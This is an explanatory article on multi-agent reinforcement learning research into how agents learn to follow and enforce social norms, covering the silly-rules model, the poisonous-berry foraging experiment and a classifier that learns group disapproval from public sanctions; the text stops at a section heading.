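# Norm-following and sanctioning agents among unfamiliar co-players in multi-agent reinforcement learning

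## What are norms, sanctions and unfamiliar co-players in multi-agent reinforcement learning?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Some researchers use such agents to study social norms, specifically how a population learns to avoid certain acts and to punish those who commit them. Usually, the agents learn both behaviours from one another. It is much less clear what happens to these behaviours when the agents' partners are strangers, who may have different rules or none.

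People often face the same problem. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that enter an established group, gives the example of a new employee at a care home. She has to learn the unwritten rules about where to walk, when anyone may change the television channel and how the residents line up for snacks.

### The game and the other players in it

The standard formal setting is the partially observed Markov game, which Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) use for a berry-foraging world in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. The game has $N$ players and a set of states $\mathcal{S}$. A state describes the whole environment at one moment, including where each player stands and which berries have grown back. An observation function gives player $i$ only a partial view of the state, $o^i = \mathcal{O}(s,i)$, typically a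 patch of pixels. All players then choose their actions $a^1, \dots, a^N$ at once, a transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state, and each player receives its own reward, $r^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$. The game is "general-sum", meaning one player's gain need not be another's loss.

An agent's policy, $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$, is the probability that it takes each action given what it observes. A neural network holds the policy, and learning consists of small changes to the network's weights. The agent's aim is to maximise its expected discounted return,

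$$V^i_{\vec{\pi}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r^i_0+\gamma\, r^i_1+\gamma^2 r^i_2+\cdots\big],$$

where $r^i_t$ is the reward that player $i$ receives at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. Late harms therefore weigh little, and they are also hard to trace to whatever caused them.

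The subscript on $V$ matters more than it looks. It is $\vec{\pi}$, the policies of all the players, and not $\pi^i$ alone. To see why, hold the other policies fixed and average over what the others will do. From agent $i$'s side, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after its own action $a^i$ is

$$P^i(s'\mid s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a^i,a^{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi^j(a^j\mid o^j),$$

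where $a^{-i}$ stands for everybody else's actions. The other players' policies sit inside what agent $i$ experiences as the laws of its world. If its co-players take to firing a punishing beam at anyone who eats red berries, then as far as agent $i$ can tell, red berries have become painful. Swap the co-players and the map stays the same, but the world does not. And since everybody learns at once, that world keeps shifting under each of them all through training. Sontuoso (2024), in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, draws the contrast with classical game theory, which asks what experienced players would settle on. Work with learning agents follows how they get there by trial and error.

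### Norms, conventions, habits

Most of this work takes its definition of a norm from a legal scholar and a political scientist. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) describe social norms as a community's evaluations of behaviour, which mark some acts as good and others as bad. The community expects any representative member to share these evaluations, so they are not private opinions. Hadfield and Weingast borrow the idea of a classifier from computer science. A group's scheme labels each act as good or bad, just as a spam filter labels each e-mail as spam or not spam.

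Because a label has no effect by itself, Köster and colleagues split the framework into a classification scheme, which labels every action as punishable or not, and an enforcement scheme, which penalises agents who take punishable actions. Below, "norm" means a group's classification of behaviour as permitted or forbidden, backed by sanctions from its members.

Groups differ in where the classification comes from. In medieval Iceland a "lawspeaker" declared the rules, and private people enforced them. Where nobody declares the rules, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, an outsider can learn the classification only by watching which acts people reliably avoid or punish, or by asking them. Similarly, the environment supplies the classification in some experiments with agents, while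 in others the agents have to learn it.

Agents can break norms, and in NormGym a forbidden move always remains physically possible. Li and colleagues write $w^j_n = 1$ if agent $j$'s move is permissible under norm $n$ and $0$ if it is not, and define the public sanction as $\omega^j = 1 - w^j_n$. An agent that goes through the wrong door briefly gets a red cross over its head and loses some reward.

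Conventions differ from norms. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines conventions as patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, such as driving on the agreed side of the road. A convention in this sense is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and people follow it because others do, with or without punishment. The paper uses conventions to define norms: behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of *sanctioning* encourages it. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the behaviour would persist if everybody stopped punishing. Drivers would still keep to their side to avoid head-on collisions, but a rule that requires people to give something up for the benefit of others would probably decay.

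In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) note that beneficial norms work in two ways, which are often intertwined. Sanctions can make cooperation worthwhile where it otherwise would not be, and a norm can settle which of several workable arrangements a group ends up with. Many real rules do both, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which police enforce with fines.

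One can also mistake a habit for a norm. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example from the ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men smoke every part of their arrows over a grill, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. This regularity alone does not show that they are following a rule. The best evidence that they are is that the others mock the one man who makes his arrows too long and uses bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a test for language-model agents, in which members of a group have personal quirks that nobody enforces and one rule that everybody enforces.

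The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a norm without reference to punishment, as a regularity that rests on people's preference to conform, given what they believe others will do and what they believe others think one ought to do. Sontuoso treats this definition as the common one. It may well be the richer notion for humans, but it is hard to apply to a neural network that maps pixels to button presses, because nobody can easily say what such a network believes about what others think is right. Defining norms by classification and enforcement requires no assumptions about beliefs. Köster and colleagues stress that their agents need not understand the concept of a rule. The agents comply by avoiding what the group's scheme marks as punishable.

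### Rules that matter and rules that do not

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish important rules, which directly benefit someone else when obeyed, from silly rules, which give nobody any direct material benefit. A speed limit is important because drivers who keep to it reduce other people's risk of an accident. A dress code that requires a head covering in public is silly in this sense. Onlookers may take offence at a bare head and may punish it, but it does them no direct material harm. In the paper's model, the potential victim gains $R$ if an important rule is obeyed and loses $R$ if it is broken, while both amounts are zero for a silly rule.

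"Silly" describes a rule's payoffs, and the people who live under such a rule may care about it intensely. If breaking a silly rule brings the same punishment as breaking an important one, an agent that has not worked out the underlying harm cannot tell them apart. Silly rules are also useful for testing, because a language model cannot have learned a made-up rule from its training text.

### Who does the punishing

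Vinitsky and colleagues define a sanctioning opportunity as a pair $(i,j)$ such that agent $i$ is in a position to punish agent $j$. If $i$ punishes $j$, that is a disapproval event, and if $i$ does not, that counts as approval. Everyone must also know which acts are sanctions. Their example is the car horn, which stings mostly because all drivers understand a honk as a reproach. It is slightly odd to count every unused opportunity as approval, but doing so lets researchers use inaction as data.

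Punishment by the injured party is retaliation, and many animals reciprocate. In third-party punishment, someone whom the act did not harm punishes the offender because the group classifies the act as wrong. The punishment can be a beating or a fine, but also mockery, criticism or exclusion.

This kind of punishment is a public good, meaning it benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a bystander who stands ready to punish loses $c$ and gains nothing from that encounter, while the victim's payoff rises from $-R$ to $+R$. The pair is better off as long as $2R$ exceeds $c$, but the bystander maximizes her own immediate payoff by leaving the punishing to someone else. If everyone does this, nobody punishes and the rule loses its force. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) describes the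 classic remedy, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's "metanorm", under which members also punish those who fail to punish. That helps, but someone still has to do the second round of punishing.

Punishers must agree on whom to punish, as well as be willing to do it. Hadfield and Weingast imagine two buyers and a seller who can gain by cheating either of them. A boycott by one buyer is too weak to deter the seller, but a boycott by both is enough. Deterrence therefore requires a buyer who was treated well to give up a trade when the other is cheated. She will do so only if she expects the other buyer to join in and if both classify the same conduct as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast deny that this is a pure coordination problem because a boycott requires a sacrifice, unlike agreeing to meet at the same café.

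Designers of learning agents often avoid the free-rider problem by giving agents a reason to sanction. In the berry experiments, an agent that hits a rule-breaker gains more reward than it loses. Vinitsky and colleagues instead give their agents a built-in motive to disapprove of whatever the group disapproves of. Both choices are reasonable, but they affect how agents behave among strangers. An agent loses the reward for sanctioning when it moves to a game that doesn't provide one. A built-in motive goes with the agent, and can do harm if the agent is wrong about what the new group forbids.

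### What "unfamiliar" can mean

An agent learns only from the situations its partners create. It gets no practice at punishing if they never break a rule, and it has no reason to comply if they never punish. If they reliably punish eating red berries, the agent may learn something general, such as "avoid what others get punished for", or it may learn only that red is bad. Both policies produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward as long as the partners stay the same, so telling them apart requires changing the partners.

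In self-play, an agent plays with the partners it trained with, and in cross-play, its partners come from a separate training run. A test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training with the new partners. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, tests agents zero-shot with co-players they never met in training. Co-players can be unfamiliar in quite different ways, which the red berries example helps to distinguish.

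The newcomers may follow the same norm. They too avoid red and punish those who eat it, though they may move differently or take aim from further away. The agent's knowledge about red is still correct, and it only has to recognise the same behaviour in players it hasn't met before.

The new individuals may instead have no norm, so they eat what they like and punish nobody. An agent that joins them is no longer punished for eating red berries. If its weights no longer change, it may go on avoiding them, but if it keeps learning, it would be expected to gradually stop. If it still punishes red-eaters, it does so alone, and unless the game rewards punishment, it bears the full loss from punishing.

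The hardest case is a group with a different norm, such as one that forbids blue berries but allows red ones. The agent's training then misleads it. It eats blue berries, for which the others punish it, and it punishes others for eating red ones, which the group allows. This situation is ordinary for people. Wynn and colleagues stress that norms vary substantially from group to group and can shift within a single episode of repeated interaction, and that sanctions are often no more than silence or avoidance. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that machines could face a similar task, with self-driving cars using stored records of sanctions to adapt to the driving customs of different cities. Good results with strangers who share the agent's norm are very limited evidence of whether it could adapt to a different one.

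### What to measure

Whether norm-following "works" among strangers is too vague to test. It breaks up into three questions that one can put numbers on.

- Does the agent keep its own rule? Here one counts how often it does what its training group forbade, out of the chances it had.
- Does it adopt the local rule? One counts violations of the host group's rule, early and late in the stay. The change matters as well as the level, since an agent that never happens to pass a blue berry has a spotless record and has learned nothing.
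- Does it punish the right acts, by local standards? This takes two figures: the share of sanctioning opportunities against violators that it uses, and the share of its punishments that land on the innocent. An agent that fires at everyone scores perfectly on the first figure.

An agent can sometimes keep its own rule and also adopt the local one. If its own group forbids red berries and the local group forbids blue ones, it can avoid both. But if one group queues on the left and the other on the right, it has to choose, and the better choice depends on the rule. A taboo on poisonous food is worth keeping among people who lack it, while a dress code from home usually is not. So adding the measures up into one score makes little sense.

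Much recent work calls these abilities "normative competence". The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines it as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. In Li and colleagues' definition, the agent must also adjust its own sanctioning. Their benchmark, NormGym, does not test this because the newcomer can only move in four directions or wait, and cannot punish anyone.

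Reward alone does not show whether an agent follows norms, because an agent can break them and still score well. In NormGym, the newcomer's reward is its task reward minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each sanction it receives. If the task is worth 10 points and $\lambda$ is 1, an agent that is sanctioned twice for breaking the rule on its way to the goal still earns 8, more than an agent that follows the rule but runs out of time. Li and colleagues therefore report "joint success", which requires finishing the task with no violations, alongside task success. They also design every test episode so that the shortest path breaks the norm, so an agent that is unaware of the norm and walks straight to its goals can have full task success and zero joint success. The best language model in their tests reached 55.3% joint success.

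A designer can tie reward to compliance more tightly. In the experiment of Wynn and colleagues, group members refuse to share their reasoning with a newcomer who breaks the norm, so following it raises the newcomer's accuracy. But a newcomer who copies the group's pointless quirks along with the rule does just as well as one who can tell them apart, unless the quirks reduce its reward. Where agents can punish, ranking newcomers by reward may even put them in the wrong order, because punishing lowers the punisher's own return. Among hosts who keep order by themselves, the newcomer with the highest return may well be the one who obeys the local rule but never enforces it.

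## Why do pointless rules help agents learn to punish and comply?

A silly rule bans something harmless, so obeying and enforcing it takes effort without directly making anyone safer or better fed. In simulations, such rules can still be worth the effort for two reasons. They let members of a group find out, at little loss to themselves, whether anyone still punishes violations, and they give agents that are still learning more practice at punishing.

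### Finding out whether anyone still punishes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the argument about information by modeling a person's decision to stay in a group or leave it. Important rules protect her only if bystanders are willing to punish violators, and she can't tell in advance how many bystanders are willing.

In each period, the model pairs the remaining members at random. For each pair, it randomly chooses who is the potential victim, who is the bystander, and which rule from the group's rulebook applies. An outsider, the "scofflaw", obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. The simulations set the victim's gain or loss under an important rule at 1. Under a silly rule she neither gains nor loses, but she still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. A member who leaves the group gets 0 from then on and never has a reason to return, because she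 learns nothing outside it that could change her mind.

If a share $\theta$ of the members are punishers, the victim under an important rule has an expected payoff of $\theta-(1-\theta)=2\theta-1$, which is positive only when punishers are in the majority. Members do not know $\theta$, so each keeps a tally of punishers, $\alpha$, and non-punishers, $\beta$, and estimates the chance that the next bystander will punish as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

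Let $d$ be the share of interactions that fall under silly rules. These interactions come on top of the important ones and do not crowd them out. To keep the expected discounted payoff from important interactions the same at every $d$, the model replaces the discount factor $\gamma$ with

$$\gamma_d = 1-(1-d)(1-\gamma).$$

For example, $\gamma_d$ is 0.999 when $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=0.9$. In effect, a member of this group has ten interactions in the time a member of a group without silly rules has one. She observes ten bystanders for every one on whom her payoff depends.

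If punishers lose nothing by showing that they are punishers, more silly rules are always better. Suppose a member stays for $1/\sqrt{1-d}$ interactions and then decides for good. As $d$ approaches 1, that number grows without limit, but the expected number of important interactions is $(1-d)/\sqrt{1-d}=\sqrt{1-d}$, which shrinks to zero. She watches 10 interactions at $d=0.99$, of which 0.1 are important on average, and 100 at $d=0.9999$, of which 0.01 are. In the limit, she learns $\theta$ exactly before risking anything.

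In reality, being ready to punish has a cost. The model subtracts a signalling cost $c$ from a punisher's payoff in every interaction, silly or important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each combination of cost and density. They began with stable groups in which 60% of members were punishers and everybody was fairly sure of it, with starting tallies of 30 to 20. In these groups, silly rules only did harm. At a cost of 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. A member can expect 0.2 as the victim in an important interaction, and she is the victim half the time, so each important interaction is worth 0.1 to her. At $d=0.9$, only one interaction in ten is important, so a punisher loses 0.2 in signalling costs for every 0.1 she gains.

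Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made members less confident by resetting the tallies to 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate stays at 60%, but a single non-punisher now pulls it down to 40%, below the point where membership is worthwhile. With the old tallies, it would have taken eleven in a row. A few unlucky encounters can therefore drive people permanently out of a sound group. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups with $d=0.9$ still existed after 250 timesteps (each long enough for one important interaction, on average), with about 50 members each. Surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised.

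In another set of simulations, only 40% of the members were punishers, so the loss of confidence was justified. Members lose more than they gain by staying in such a group, so a quick collapse is better. Groups with many silly rules mostly collapsed within a few timesteps, while groups with few took much longer. Silly rules that are easy to follow thus make members' beliefs about enforcement more accurate, whether punishers are common or rare.

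If members check on their group by watching how bystanders react to silly violations, a newcomer that ignores these violations takes away some of their evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignore drivers' silly rules would weaken a human group in the same way as having fewer silly rules, but they leave the question open.

Members in this model know all the rules from the first period, and punishers punish by design. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, agents have to learn both the rules and how to punish.

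### A game with one poisonous berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published a short conference version of their experiment in 2020 and the full version in 2022, as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Eight agents forage in a two-dimensional world of 33 by 12 pixels for episodes of 1,000 time steps. Each agent sees a patch of 15 by 15 pixels around itself and can move, turn or fire a "punishing beam" at a nearby agent.

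The berries come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. They grow back fast enough that the agents do not have to compete for food. The pink ones are poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats one, the berries it eats start yielding 1 point each instead of 4.

An agent would benefit from avoiding pink berries. If it eats one berry every ten steps, losing 3 points on every later berry amounts to a loss of roughly 11 points in present value, given the experiment's discount factor of 0.99. The pink berry brought only 4 points, and a berry of another colour would have brought the same. But it is hard to learn that the pink berry caused the loss, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. By the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten about ten other berries and may have had several run-ins with other agents. Köster and colleagues also trained the networks on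 sequences of 100 steps, exactly as long as the delay, which probably made the connection even harder to learn.

An agent that eats a taboo berry becomes "marked" and appears in a different colour to the other agents. It cannot see its own mark. If it could, it would know immediately which berry was taboo and would have nothing left to learn from being punished. The mark stays until another agent hits the marked agent with the beam.

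Agents can fire at anyone at any time, but the payoffs depend on whether the target has a mark.

| Target | Agent that fires | Agent it hits | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | −20 + 35 = +15 | −35 | −20 |

Punishment always lowers the group's total reward, even when it hits the right agent. The punisher, however, gains 15 for hitting a marked player, nearly as much as from eating four berries, and loses 20 for hitting an unmarked one. An agent that cannot tell the two apart should fire only if the chance $p$ that its target is marked satisfies $15p > 20(1-p)$, which means $p$ must exceed 4/7, or about 57%. The penalty of 20 is meant to stop agents from shooting at everybody. Köster and colleagues suggest that it stands in for a further layer of punishment, aimed at those who punish the innocent, that the game does not model.

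A harmless taboo berry earns an agent 4 points and a hit takes away 35, so eating the berry lowers the agent's expected score once the chance of a hit exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. A little enforcement is therefore enough to make compliance the better choice, provided the agent can work out what the hit was for.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

- With no rules, no colour is taboo. Nobody ever gets a mark, and firing the beam never pays.
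- With the important rule, only the poisonous berry is taboo.
- With the silly rule, the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo, and the punishment for eating either is the same. The important rule remains in force here.

Each population had 12 agents, each with its own neural network, and 8 of them were randomly chosen to play in each episode. Fifteen populations trained under the important rule and fifteen under the silly rule. The networks started with random weights, so at first the agents moved and fired at random.

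### Punishment first, compliance later

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the share of time they spent poisoned did not fall at any point in training. In both conditions with a taboo, that share quickly dropped below the level without rules, because agents that eat the pink berry are hit by another agent much sooner than the poison takes effect. After the initial learning, the groups with a taboo also collected more total reward than the groups without rules, even after subtracting all the losses from punishment.

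Both sides lose points when an agent hits an unmarked player, and the agents learned to stop doing this first. These mistaken punishments fell fastest where there were no rules, as one would expect, since agents there had nothing to gain from firing at anyone. Hits on marked players rose steeply and then declined.

The number of hits may have fallen because agents were breaking fewer taboos or because they had got worse at punishing. The time agents spent marked does not help much in telling these apart, because it falls both when agents break fewer rules and when others punish them sooner. But the number of taboo berries eaten fell at the same time as the number of hits, which supports the first explanation. The agents had first become good at punishing, and this had then taught them to comply.

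Adding the silly rule made things worse at first. With two taboo colours instead of one, agents ate more taboo berries and were punished more, and the group lost 20 points with each punishment. But violations fell faster in the populations with two taboos and ended at a lower level, so these agents eventually ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with only one colour to avoid. They also spent less time poisoned.

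Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared the collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards, in each of them. The silly rule brought a higher return in three periods:

| Period of training | Test statistic, $t(28)$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 |

With ten comparisons, a cautious significance threshold is $p < 0.005$, which the sixth period does not meet. The advantage is solid only in the fourth and fifth periods, roughly the middle of training.

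Agents with the extra taboo continued to avoid the poison better, but their group's advantage in total reward did not last. In 2020, Köster and colleagues offered two possible reasons, without establishing which was right. Maintaining a useless rule may have kept reducing the group's reward, or agents may have avoided poison in clumsy ways, such as by moving more slowly in general. In either case, the silly rule helps during learning, but it is much less clear that a group should keep it after learning its other rules.

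### More practice at the same skill

A second, useless taboo makes agents better at avoiding the poison. Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between punishing and complying. To punish, an agent has to notice that another player has changed colour, chase it, line up the beam and fire. These steps are the same whichever berry the offender ate. To comply, an agent has to recognise a forbidden berry by its colour before eating it, and learning that pink is forbidden doesn't help it judge any other colour.

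A second taboo therefore gives agents more practice at punishing. More players are marked, so an agent that is still firing more or less at random has more chances to hit one and collect 15 points. As the agents' aim improves, punishment becomes quicker and more certain, so an offender can more easily connect the loss of 35 points with the berry it has just eaten. This also helps enforce the taboo on the poisonous berry, because an agent that has learned to chase players for eating the harmless berry will chase them for eating the poisonous one too.

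*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier manuscript of the study, distinguishes this explanation from the information argument. Silly rules provide useful experience in both cases. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that experience helps members estimate how many of the others will punish. In the berry game, it helps agents with the more basic task of learning how the pixels they see and the buttons they press relate to the rewards they get.

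This also explains why the effect would be hard to find with ordinary game theory, where "punish" is usually a single move that a player can make perfectly without practice.

The explanation does not require the extra rule to be pointless. A second useful taboo ought to give the same practice and also prevent some harm. But as the 2021 manuscript points out, a group has to know something about causes to come up with useful rules, whereas it can make up silly ones at any time. People often don't know which of their rules are useful. In many cultures that depend on maize, for example, cooks soak it in an alkaline solution, which prevents long-term damage to health, but they often don't know that this is the reason for doing it.

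Punishing carries over easily from one rule to the other because offenders look the same whichever taboo they have broken. An agent that has learned to shoot at marked players has already learned to enforce both rules, and it never needs to see the violation. This result may not extend to people, who have to recognise bad table manners and a broken promise by quite different signs, so practice with one may help only a little with the other.

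### Testing the explanation

The experimenters chose which populations got the second taboo, so the taboo caused the differences between the conditions. Köster and colleagues separately tested, in several ways, whether it did so by giving agents practice at punishing.

The first analysis compared populations within the same condition. If practice matters, populations that punish more early in training should suffer less poisoning later. This was clearly so under the important rule, where the correlation between punishment in the first fifth of training and time spent poisoned in the second fifth was −0.79 ($p=0.0004$) across the 15 populations. Under the silly rule it was only −0.39 ($p=0.15$), too weak to rule out chance. The 2021 manuscript had reported a somewhat stronger correlation for the silly rule, −0.5 ($p=0.057$).

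All the populations with two taboos punished a lot early on and spent little time poisoned later, so they varied less, which could plausibly explain the weaker correlation. Extra practice may also stop helping once agents have had plenty of it. Still, the link is weakest in the two-taboo condition that the practice explanation is meant to account for.

Such correlations are hard to interpret because the agents in a population constantly react to one another, so Köster and colleagues also tested agents individually. They took copies of each agent from 20 points in training and put each copy in a small room containing only a berry or a marked player. They then counted the steps before the agent ate the berry or fired at the player, up to a limit of 30. The agents did not learn during these trials. With 12 agents per population, 20 copies of each agent and 20 repetitions, there were 4,800 trials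 per population for each type of room.

In this setting, too, agents from both conditions with rules avoided the poisonous berry, while agents trained without rules did not. Agents from the silly-rule condition also avoided the harmless taboo berry, and they learned both to avoid the poison and to punish a marked player faster than agents from the important-rule condition. No other agents were around to influence them, so these differences must come from what the agents themselves had learned.

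The individual tests showed similar correlations. Agents that were quick to fire at a marked player early in training were less likely to eat the poisonous berry later. The correlation was −0.86 ($p<0.0001$) under the important rule and −0.46 ($p=0.085$) under the silly rule.

These tests don't rule out that some populations simply learn everything faster than others, in which case early punishing and later compliance would be correlated even if neither caused the other. A better test would give agents more marked targets to practise punishing without adding a second taboo. If they then learned to avoid the poison sooner, practice would be the obvious reason.

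In the 2020 version, Köster and colleagues varied the game and found that the silly rule helped more when groups were larger, when there were more types of berry and when the poison took longer to act. With more types of berry or a longer delay, an agent is less likely to identify the poison by itself, so it depends more on punishment. In a more crowded world, punishers are closer to the nearest offender and have more violations to see. These results are what one would expect if the benefit comes through punishment, although they do not show how much of it comes from practice.

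Agents could avoid poison by standing still, but they would then collect few berries and collective return would fall. In the middle of training, collective return rose, so inactivity alone cannot explain the gain in those periods. Late in training, when the advantage in reward is gone, inactivity could still be part of the explanation.

### What the game builds in

The agents never have to agree on what is forbidden, because the environment decides which colours are taboo, marks every offender immediately and without error, and shows the mark to all the other players. Real groups argue about such things, so the agents' perfect agreement from the first step of training is unrealistic. Vinitsky and colleagues remove it by having agents learn from sanctions which acts their group disapproves of. The rule's arbitrary content is less of a problem, since *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts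 for Norms of Rationality* holds that the processes by which norms arise put little constraint on what those norms require.

The environment also rewards enforcement, which removes the free-rider problem. Köster and colleagues say they have not shown how a willingness to punish could evolve. They mention possible origins, such as victims rewarding those who help them retaliate, or people punishing those who fail to punish. They expect that if the game marked agents who let an offender go, other agents would learn to punish those agents too, but they did not test this.

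The experiment shows that groups can benefit from silly rules while learning, but it does not explain why human societies have so many of them. Other explanations may also be true. Silly rules may be an easy way to signal who belongs to the group. They may also survive because people inherit many rules at once and cannot tell the useful ones from the rest. Populations of 12 agents are also too small to represent a society.

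For the question of unfamiliar co-players, the most serious gap is that the agents in each population knew only one set of rules and only each other. Each episode drew 8 of the 12 agents, so any two met in about 42% of episodes. An agent's co-players therefore changed between episodes, but they had all learned under the same taboos. The empty-room trials put agents in a new place with objects they already knew.

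An agent that has learned to fire at marked players would probably be useful in any group that uses the same mark, even if different berries cause it. Its eating habits may carry over only in part. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that important rules differ between groups only for a reason, whereas silly rules can differ without one. An agent joining a new group should therefore keep avoiding the poisonous berry but be ready to drop the other taboo. The agents in the berry game would struggle to do this, because they learned both taboos through the same loss of 35 points.

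The experiment did not test whether agents can learn a new group's silly rule. Wynn and colleagues later wrote 48 silly norms to test this in language models, which have to infer each norm from the group's behaviour. Some of the norms were adapted from a set of writing instructions, such as a minimum of 400 words. The direct test in the berry game would be to place an agent trained under one taboo in a population trained under another.

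## How can an agent learn from public sanctions what its group disapproves of?

In the berry game, the environment chose the taboo berries and marked everyone who ate one. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents start without any rule and have to infer what their group has come to forbid from whom the others punish. Their design, the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), adds a classifier and a small extra reward to an ordinary reinforcement learner. The classifier learns from public sanctions to predict what the group disapproves of, and the reward encourages the agent to punish in line with its predictions.

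An ordinary reinforcement learner learns from its own rewards. When it sees one agent punish another, its reward doesn't change, so it has nothing to learn from. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* stresses that among people, a sanction also shows everyone who sees or hears about it what is normal.

Other methods get selfish learners to cooperate by letting them see each other's rewards or policies. Vinitsky and colleagues want to avoid that. A car company may regard its cars' reward function as a trade secret, or may have built it from customers' private data. A human driver cannot broadcast a reward at all, but any driver can show disapproval by honking.

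### The public record

In these experiments, agents punish with a "zapping" beam that reaches three grid cells ahead, so agent $i$ has a sanctioning opportunity towards agent $j$ whenever $j$ is in range and the beam is ready. If $i$ zaps $j$ at that point, it counts as a disapproval event, and if not, as an approval event.

After every step, all agents receive the same list of what happened at the last one:

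$$\mathcal{B}=\{(i,j,c,z) : (i,j)\in\mathcal{J}(s)\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{J}(s)$ is the set of sanctioning opportunities in state $s$, $c$ is the context in which agent $i$ made its decision, and $z$ is 1 if $i$ zapped $j$ and 0 if it did not. In principle the context is everything $i$ has seen and done so far, but in these games a single picture is enough because the agents' colours reflect their recent behaviour. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to seeing a child with chocolate all over its face and knowing that it stole the cookie without having seen the theft.

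The list is like gossip that spreads instantly, or a database that every self-driving car can read and write. It keeps rewards and policies private, but each entry reveals what an agent saw when deciding whether to punish. For cars, this would mean uploading dashcam footage. The list also doesn't record motives, so when an agent zaps a rival to get at a berry, the entry looks the same as one for a zap meant to show disapproval.

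### Training the classifier

Each agent has its own classifier, a small neural network that takes the picture $c$ and returns $p$, the predicted probability of a zap. For each update, the training procedure draws $P=32$ disapproval events and $P'=1{,}024$ approval events at random from recent play and computes the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_i+\frac{1}{P'}\sum_{j=1}^{P'}\log(1-p_j)\right).$$

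The first sum runs over the zaps and the second over the opportunities to zap that agents passed up. The factor $\lambda$, set to 0.01, controls how strongly the classifier learns relative to the rest of the agent. The loss is small when the classifier gives high probabilities to zaps that happened and low ones to zaps that did not.

In a batch of two zaps and two passed-up opportunities, the classifier might assign 0.8 and 0.6 to the zaps and 0.1 and 0.3 to the passed-up opportunities. The average of $\log 0.8$ and $\log 0.6$ is −0.37, and the average of $\log 0.9$ and $\log 0.7$ is −0.23, so the loss before scaling is 0.60. A classifier that always output 0.5 would have a loss of 1.39. If the classifier had assigned only 0.2 to the first zap, the loss would have more than doubled, to 1.29.

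The formula averages zaps and non-zaps separately, so the two groups carry equal weight however rare zaps are. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. The prediction that minimises the loss for a context $c$ is

$$p^*(c)=\frac{P(c\mid\text{zap})}{P(c\mid\text{zap})+P(c\mid\text{no zap})},$$

which exceeds 0.5 exactly when agents punish in that context more often than they do on average. Suppose agents zap at 2% of all opportunities, but at 5% of those where the other agent is grey. The best prediction for a grey agent is then 0.72. The classifier would label being grey as disapproved, even though grey agents get away with it 95 times out of 100.

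### Rewarding punishment that agrees with the group

The classifier affects behaviour through a "pseudoreward", a reward that the designers add during training on top of what the game pays. When an agent zaps another, it receives

$$\tilde r=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if } p\ge 0.5,\\ -\beta & \text{if } p<0.5,\end{cases}$$

and it receives nothing extra if it does not zap. In the berry-planting game described below, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.4. An agent whose classifier returns 0.72 for a grey neighbour gains 0.2 by zapping it. If the classifier returns 0.3 for a green neighbour, zapping that one costs the agent 0.4. The agent doesn't have to guess which case it is in, because the classifier's prediction is one of the inputs to its policy.

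The pseudoreward applies only to punishing, which therefore depends on the agent's own classifier. An agent gets nothing for avoiding what its classifier labels as disapproved, so if it complies, it does so because the others zap it. A zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50. A second zap before the mark fades removes the target from the game for 25 steps and takes away 10 points.

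### Two games with several ways to cooperate

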